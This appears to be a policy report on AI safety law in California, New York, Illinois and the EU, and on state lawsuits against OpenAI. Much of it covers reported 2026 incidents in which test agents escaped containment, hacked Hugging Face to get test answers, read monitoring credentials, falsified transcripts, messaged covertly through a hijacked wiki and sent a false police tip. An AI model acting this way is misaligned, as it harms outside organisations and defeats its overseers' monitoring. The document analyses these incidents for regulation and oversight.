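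The Carnegie report judges SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that legislators can use to write better laws later. By that standard, a year without penalties is not a failure. But the report identifies several gaps. California still has to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident information. It also needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, sufficient reporting from developers on serious incidents, and a way to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would take over designing their successors.

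SB 53 relies on companies to choose their own rules and disclose their own results, but the legislature removed the audits that would have verified them. The report's title describes this weakness well. The report's contributors have varied interests in the outcome, as one writer now works at Anthropic and one adviser at OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly weakened. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, the larger of which OpenAI earns in about half an hour.

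The act nevertheless goes further than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office to oversee large developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. As in California, the attorney general brings the lawsuits. Under the terms Hochul agreed to, the duties begin on January 1, 2027, so safety staff do not yet have any duties under the law to enforce.

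Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI. With three states involved, a developer could face enforcement by more than one set of officials. A misleading statement in a framework it publishes everywhere could break several laws at once. But three penalties of the size California allows would still total very little, and because the laws are similar, they probably share some gaps.

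### Newsom's order and the proposed changes

On September 18, 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Newsom signed an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) did not itself impose any new duties on developers. It told the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law by November 16, and to consider four in particular:

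- placing independent verification organisations inside the largest developers' labs to carry out regular audits;
- having such organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those of the summer.

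The order also sped up two laws that Newsom had signed that month. By May 1, 2027, the agency must publish the criteria and procedures for organisations seeking state certification as verifiers of AI systems. The deadline for work on a registry of AI auditors is December 1, 2027. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire a verifier, so the agency had to address in its recommendations whether verification should be compulsory.

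Proposals published on November 18 would have California set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, explains that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

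The recommendations would fix several of SB 53's weaknesses. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. It might also assign verifiers to companies, because one that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers.

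Compulsory verification would help safety staff more than a larger fine would. Once an outside organisation has to check whether the company followed its framework, a manager can no longer assume that a skipped test will go unnoticed. Minimum standards would also limit how vague a framework could be. Neither the governor's summary nor Johnson's article mentions raising the $1 million cap, but the shutdown power would be a far larger financial threat, since a single day without sales would cost OpenAI as much as 137 maximum penalties.

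None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026, and Newsom is about to leave office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The industry persuaded the legislature to remove audits from SB 53 in 2025 and will probably fight them again, though the break-ins have made its case harder to argue. Federal law can also override SB 53, and the Trump administration has been trying to block state AI laws. For now, a safety researcher in California can cite the company's own framework, a small penalty, and the possibility of a stronger law in 2027.

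## The AI agent break-ins of summer 2026 as a test of both laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found that its models had got into the systems of three other organisations. SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most capable models were in force by then, though the European Commission couldn't enforce the EU rules until August 2.

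### What happened and who disclosed it

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block them. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and were supposed to have no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents got online and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to.

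Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company that day without realising that its own agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

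OpenAI's August technical report made the attack look worse. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing. On October 1, OpenAI said it had warned over 100 organisations of possible break-ins by its agents (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

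Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic said its models had not deliberately tried to escape. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. One model stopped when it identified its target as real, while an older one continued.

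On October 9 Anthropic reported more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

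### The AI Office's inquiries

On July 31, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

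Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed on October 14 that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but didn't name the companies. Its August requests covered the same three subjects, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received separate letters about the break-ins.

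In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The question about changed practices is the most useful one to safety staff, because a company would find it awkward to state in writing that it had changed nothing.

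On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company broke the law. A request for information is not an accusation, and even formal proceedings could end without a fine.

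If the Commission opened proceedings, other developers would still learn that a badly contained test can lead to a case. The Commission would also show some willingness to confront Washington. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under competition rules for digital markets, according to The Next Web. But three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to use all the Commission's powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

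### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, development and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and it says the prototype was never intended for public release. Read literally, the Act never applied to the prototype, however much damage it did. The companies could also argue that other laws already deal with hacking, and that developers should be able to tell from a law's text whether they risk a fine.

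Commission officials disagree, according to Faisal, and think the exemption no longer covers a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the lab, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This makes sense as policy, because research is exempt so that companies can experiment in private, and an attack on another company isn't private. But Article 2(8) exempts an activity based on when it takes place, and a court might not accept an exception based on the activity's effects.

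The Commission has a stronger argument over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. DIGITAL SME, which represents small European technology companies, points out that Sol is available in Europe and that its provider has duties under the Act. The Commission could argue that OpenAI failed in its Article 55 duty to assess and reduce the risks of developing Sol, and use the prototype as part of its evidence. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

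The Act also requires developers to attack their own models to find weaknesses. It would be odd for a law to require these tests but not cover how safely a company runs them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law research institute LawAI, notes that some legal scholars go further. They argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although enforcement begins only at launch. On that reading, the Act would cover Sol throughout the incident, but still not a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

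A case about Sol therefore looks much safer for the Commission than a case about the prototype alone. But the attack took place before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so OpenAI might argue that it can't be fined for earlier conduct. Anthropic's position depends on when each of its three models went on sale, and one of them was also an internal research model.

A win for the companies would also affect safety staff outside these two cases. An employee who thinks a test environment is insecure couldn't cite the AI Act until the model was close to release, and perhaps never if the company planned to use the model only internally.

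### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Even if the Act covers the model, a developer has to report only a "serious incident". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI considers harm to property the only plausible match for the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any.

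The definition fits badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular use, such as software in a hospital, and later applied it to general-purpose models without changing it. In its guidelines, the Commission has tried to close the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, requires a report if a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to such a breach. LawAI thinks this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. About 1,200 agents were involved in the incident and some 700 of them took part in the attack, so it would be hard to call the breach minor.

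Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but was inconsistent about other incidents, as LawAI and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describe.

| OpenAI incident in 2026 | When it happened | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages | Spring | Yes, but the Commission won't say when |
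| Agents flooded a public software registry, RubyGems, with hundreds of packages, some meant to steal credentials | May | No |
| Agents breached an Australian government health portal | June | OpenAI hasn't said |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | July | Yes |

The date of the wiki report matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", so a developer that reports late may be breaking the Act. When the Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. A developer that reports only what has already reached the press gives the regulator little new information.

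### Why the attack fell below California's threshold

California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the act's four categories of reportable incident clearly don't apply, because they require harm.

Under the act, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, and neither happened. "Loss of control" describes the break-ins quite well in ordinary English, but the same condition applies. The damage reported at Hugging Face was also far below the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

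That leaves deception of the developer, which has several requirements. Arnold and Llerena worked through them soon after the attack, when few details were public.

They weren't sure the agents had been deceptive, since the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. Later evidence makes deception look more likely. LawAI reports that some agents falsified the transcripts of their activity, which hides something from whoever reads them. The agents had also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tools, though this doesn't prove that they used the credentials to avoid detection.

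The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to produce it. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this requirement, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to test whether OpenAI's agents would deceive it and attack a real company.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could say that the attack cost little money and injured nobody, so it fell far short of the act's definition of a catastrophe. A reasonable reply is that one of SB 53's catastrophic risks is a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and these agents showed they could do that against a well-defended company. But the act doesn't define how much extra risk is "material", and the developer is the first to decide.

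The model also has to be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI says public information doesn't show whether the prototype passed that threshold. If it didn't, OpenAI would have had a duty to report only because of Sol's part in the attack.

Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well. At least at first, its models treated their actions as part of the task the company had given them, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests that they tried to deceive the company.

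If the attorney general challenged OpenAI's reading in court and won, the maximum penalty for failing to report the attack would be $1 million. A compulsory report would also have required less information than OpenAI published in its July 21 post. The developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short, plain description.

### The argument over the narrower law

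Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in choosing it over SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training began, so the state might have had a case against OpenAI over how it contained its prototype. It's much harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack.

California could have closed the reporting gap without SB 1047, though. In late amendments to SB 53, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those "that actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis. The law's injury requirement is the main reason the state had no right to a report on the year's most prominent loss of control.

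Defenders of the narrower law say that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work. In a Carnegie Endowment report published after the break-ins, Ziosi and others still defend SB 53 as a first step, though they accept that the state needs enough information about serious incidents.

This is a good argument against writing detailed safety methods into a statute, but a weak one against compulsory reporting. If the purpose of SB 53 is to collect evidence, a definition that excludes the Hugging Face attack defeats that purpose. Reporting also burdens companies less than most safety rules do. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may not know whether an incident shows increased risk until someone has investigated it, but the report is supposed to start that investigation.

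On August 24, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then OpenAI had disclosed its worst incident, and stricter rules would make its competitors disclose theirs. In late October, California legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

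LawAI recommends a list of easily recognised events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or autonomously attacking a computer system, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of the computing power used to train them. An engineer who found such an event could then tell a manager that the company had to report it, without first having to argue about what "materially increased" means.

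### Reach and detection

If an internal prototype breaks into another company without injuring anyone, its developer may not have to report the attack under either law. SB 53 clearly applies to models that a company uses only internally, but it doesn't require a report of an attack that injures nobody. The AI Act, as the Commission reads it, does require a report of such an attack, but it may not apply to a model used only internally.

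No regulator is known to have detected any of these incidents. Hugging Face itself noticed the attack on its systems, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic looked for it only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the European think tank cep, argues that the goodwill of two companies is a weak foundation for a security regime. It notes that aviation solved a similar problem with independent accident investigators, whose work also covers test flights.

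More inspectors would help less than one might expect, because break-ins are rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into real systems in six of them, about one in 23,500. A regulator reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. The company can search all of its transcripts with its own software, so finding break-ins depends in practice on whether it has a reason to look.

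A developer currently has reasons not to search its records for break-ins by its models. Anthropic searched its records, published what it found, and may now face a formal investigation. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report, and the organisations its models had broken into might never have found out. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission can still ask what led to the incident.

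LawAI suggests protecting companies that report promptly from sanctions, as aviation regulators do, or at least treating them as acting in good faith. For California, it proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by not looking. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, but SB 53 does not. A safety researcher in California who wants a month to search old transcripts therefore has no law to cite when asking for the time and money, and any evidence the search finds could be used against the company.

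## State attorneys general using general law against OpenAI

A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and enforces many laws that have nothing to do with AI. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used charity law to get promises from OpenAI about how it would make safety decisions. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

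### Why two states had a say in the restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charitable Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later set up a for-profit company to raise money from investors, and kept control of it. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control.

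A charity's directors can't simply give its assets to investors, because the assets must serve the charity's purpose. The intended beneficiaries usually can't sue to enforce this, so the attorney general acts for them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, including one incorporated in Delaware.

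Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring plan in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to analyse it. California Attorney General Bonta's investigation took about a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). During the reviews, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

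Bonta and Jennings had an advantage that the FTC lacks when it deals with a first offender. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed that while investors waited. The attorneys general had this advantage without having to prove that OpenAI had broken any law.

### What the states obtained

OpenAI and Bonta's office signed an agreement on October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced similar conditions the next day. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives a central role to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

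The committee oversees safety and security in both the development and deployment of models, so it also oversees internal tests. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. They must send Bonta's office a copy of the contract.

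Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives any safety information its members receive. When deciding safety or security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the invented example, they would have to ignore the $200 million gain from an early release.

OpenAI must notify Bonta's office in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how far in advance. The nonprofit has to give at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own special voting shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. Notice gives the state time to go to court, but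 not a veto. Senior company staff must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The committee already had most of its powers under a board resolution of September 2024, and the memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". The states mainly made it harder for OpenAI to take those powers away. This has some value, since a company can abolish a voluntary safety committee that becomes inconvenient.

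### Comparison with a consent order

The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook is the natural comparison, because it also created a board committee to deal with one kind of risk.

| | Facebook's FTC order, 2019 | OpenAI's memorandum with California, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Privacy committee of independent directors | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit |
| Power before a launch | Staff must review privacy risks and record their decisions | The committee can halt the release |
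| Protected employees | Compliance officers whom only the committee can remove | None |
| Personal responsibility | The chief executive certifies compliance every quarter | None |
| Penalty for a breach | Civil penalties for each violation | None specified, but either side can take a dispute to court in San Francisco |

The memorandum is probably the closest thing to a consent order on catastrophic risk that any frontier developer has signed. It is stronger than Facebook's order in one respect, because it includes an explicit power to stop a launch. It also has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing.

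It does much less for employees. The committee is made up of part-time directors, while the people who test models are company employees with no right under the memorandum to take a concern to the committee. A researcher who reaches Kolter has a powerful ally, but one whose manager blocks the warning gets more help from the whistleblower channel that SB 53 requires.

The threat behind the memorandum is also weak. The FTC could demand $5 billion from Facebook for violating an order, but Bonta would have to ask a judge to make OpenAI comply. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, so a serious falsehood might let the state reopen the matter. A judge would still be reluctant to take apart a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The states can't use this method against Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic, because none of them began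 as a charity.

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

In May 2026 Kolter testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested delays to two models. He said that at other times its requests for more data had held up a release, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. The testimony shows that the committee can slow OpenAI down, but it doesn't include dates or reasons for the delays, so they may have come before the states' agreement.

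The campaign's report is more critical of the committee's resources. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. OpenAI also had not published the contract setting out the approval right, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as matters of "safety and security". Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The memorandum required a second director who was not on that board by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named one by September.

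The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds its special voting shares. Its board can decide to give those shares up, and nearly all the directors making that decision would also be directors of the company. The advocates want OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive a stock market listing.

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of the arrangement. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later had the committee oversee the company's investigation. Bonta's office doesn't appear to have been well informed despite a year of regular meetings, since the lawsuit says OpenAI admitted most of its incidents only recently.

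### The investigation and the complaint

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued 47 days later, whereas the FTC had announced no charges more than two years after sending OpenAI its own compulsory demand for evidence.

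The defendants are the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that the safety committee belongs to. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

In the complaint, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about safety. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. He alleges that the company knew the models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

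OpenAI's own disclosures support part of this. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed a server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyberattack testing three days later. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning didn't run on these tests.

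Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to an AI-assisted summary of the complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), these include the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older safety policy. The framework called for continuous, robust monitoring, which OpenAI allegedly never put in place.

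According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, but the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, which would make it hard for Bonta to find out how serious they were.

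OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The case therefore tests whether the state can detect incidents as well as punish developers for them. If OpenAI faces no consequences for disclosing so little, other developers will learn that they can do the same.

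OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The objection about being singled out has some force, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into real systems and California hasn't sued either company. But it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI gave the public false assurances.

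### What OpenAI could lose

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. The state also seeks restitution of money OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

The total depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control counted once against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took during the attack counted instead, it would be $88 million. To match the $200 million gain in the invented example, the state would need to prove 40,000 violations by each defendant.

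It could reach that number by counting misleading statements or the people who received them. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, with individual marketing communications counted as violations. OpenAI would argue that hardly anyone buys ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models, so a judge might set a much lower figure.

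A court order would probably matter more than the fine. It could require OpenAI to isolate its test environments, keep its monitoring on and let outsiders check both. Under California law, a company that intentionally violates such an order faces a further penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If OpenAI settled on those terms, its safety staff would have a binding document to cite, as Twitter's security employees did.

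### Why a broad law reached the attack

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Unlike SB 53, it has no computing threshold or list of reportable incidents. Legislators didn't have to predict what a dangerous event would look like, because a judge can consider the conduct after it has happened.

The law can also apply to promises that OpenAI left out of its SB 53 framework. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework is narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. It applies mostly to models that outsiders can use, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. If a company breaks a public promise that goes beyond its SB 53 framework, Bonta can try to treat the breach as fraud on the public.

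This resembles the FTC's early use of Section 5 against companies that broke their privacy policies. California's version is stronger in some ways. The FTC generally can't fine a first offender, but California can seek penalties immediately. The California Attorney General's complaint in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*, describes these penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition. The state can also ask a court for restitution, a route the US Supreme Court closed to the FTC in 2021. And it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement, only that the public was likely to be deceived.

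The "unlawful" part of the law lets the state sue over violations of other statutes. The Institute for Law & AI expects California to use it to enforce a training data disclosure act that has no enforcement clause of its own. Bonta could probably use it against violations of SB 53 too, by arguing that a company that didn't follow its framework had also competed unfairly. SB 53 is not one of the main grounds for the current case, though.

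OpenAI can object that the legislature debated what to require of AI developers, passed SB 53, and left out the duties that Bonta now wants a judge to impose. This is a serious argument about fairness, and critics of the FTC made a similar one, but it is weaker as a legal defence. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that the Unfair Competition Law can't be used to punish conduct the legislature has permitted, but that conduct isn't permitted merely because the legislature hasn't prohibited it.

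The law appeals to safety staff mainly because it covers so much. An engineer who wants monitoring software to run during a risky test can tell a manager that California sued OpenAI over this very issue, but can't say precisely what the law requires. Privacy officers gained influence from this kind of uncertainty, but only because their employers expected the FTC to keep bringing cases.

### Public nuisance, slow courts and elected officials

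Bonta's other main claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Traditional examples include blocking a road or polluting a river. A judge can order the responsible party to remove the danger before it injures anyone, which suits a case about future break-ins. But the known damage was to Hugging Face and a handful of other organisations, and it isn't obvious which public right a badly contained test violates. Bonta answers that the models endanger anything connected to the internet (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

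Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance verdict against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer doesn't control its product after selling it. That argument would not help OpenAI much, since its agents were running in its own tests when they attacked.

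The lead paint case also shows how long such a case can take. Local governments filed it in 2000, and it settled for $305 million in 2019. The case against OpenAI should move faster, and a judge could grant a temporary order early if the state asked for one. Even so, a judgment might not come until 2029, and executives may worry more about documents and testimony that become public before then.

The threat also depends heavily on the attorney general's priorities. Bonta sued over Hugging Face but has not brought a public case over OpenAI's missing SB 53 risk tiers, although that case would have been far simpler to prove. A successor could settle the lawsuit cheaply. California also benefits from OpenAI's success. The 2025 memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides and commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state. But Bonta's office has been preparing for more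 of this work. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

Lawsuits from other states make OpenAI's legal risk less dependent on one person. At least eight states were already suing the company when California filed, according to Boone, over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. Florida, which has a Republican attorney general, sued in June 2026 under similar laws against deceptive practices and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state asked for up to $10,000 per violation and named Altman personally as a defendant. A chief executive may take a personal lawsuit more seriously than a fine the company can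 pay. But the eight states' claims concern what ChatGPT tells its users, so they would not replace California's case about how OpenAI tests models before release.

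## Safety institutes that cannot compel

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart have studied frontier models more closely than any attorney general has, sometimes before release and with the safeguards switched off. They do this by agreement with the developers. Neither can demand access to a model, fine a company or delay a release.

### Two institutes and their agreements

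Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute, AISI, is part of the government's technology department and says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department.

The British and US institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government told its institute to focus on crime and national security and to leave out bias and free speech. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the government's main contact for the AI industry. Both bodies kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their work changed less than one might expect from the new names. The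 US center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

The US center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) put the center's budget at $15 million and cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI plan.

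In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The British government published legally non-binding memorandums with the same two companies in 2025. In May 2026, AISI announced a similar partnership with Microsoft.

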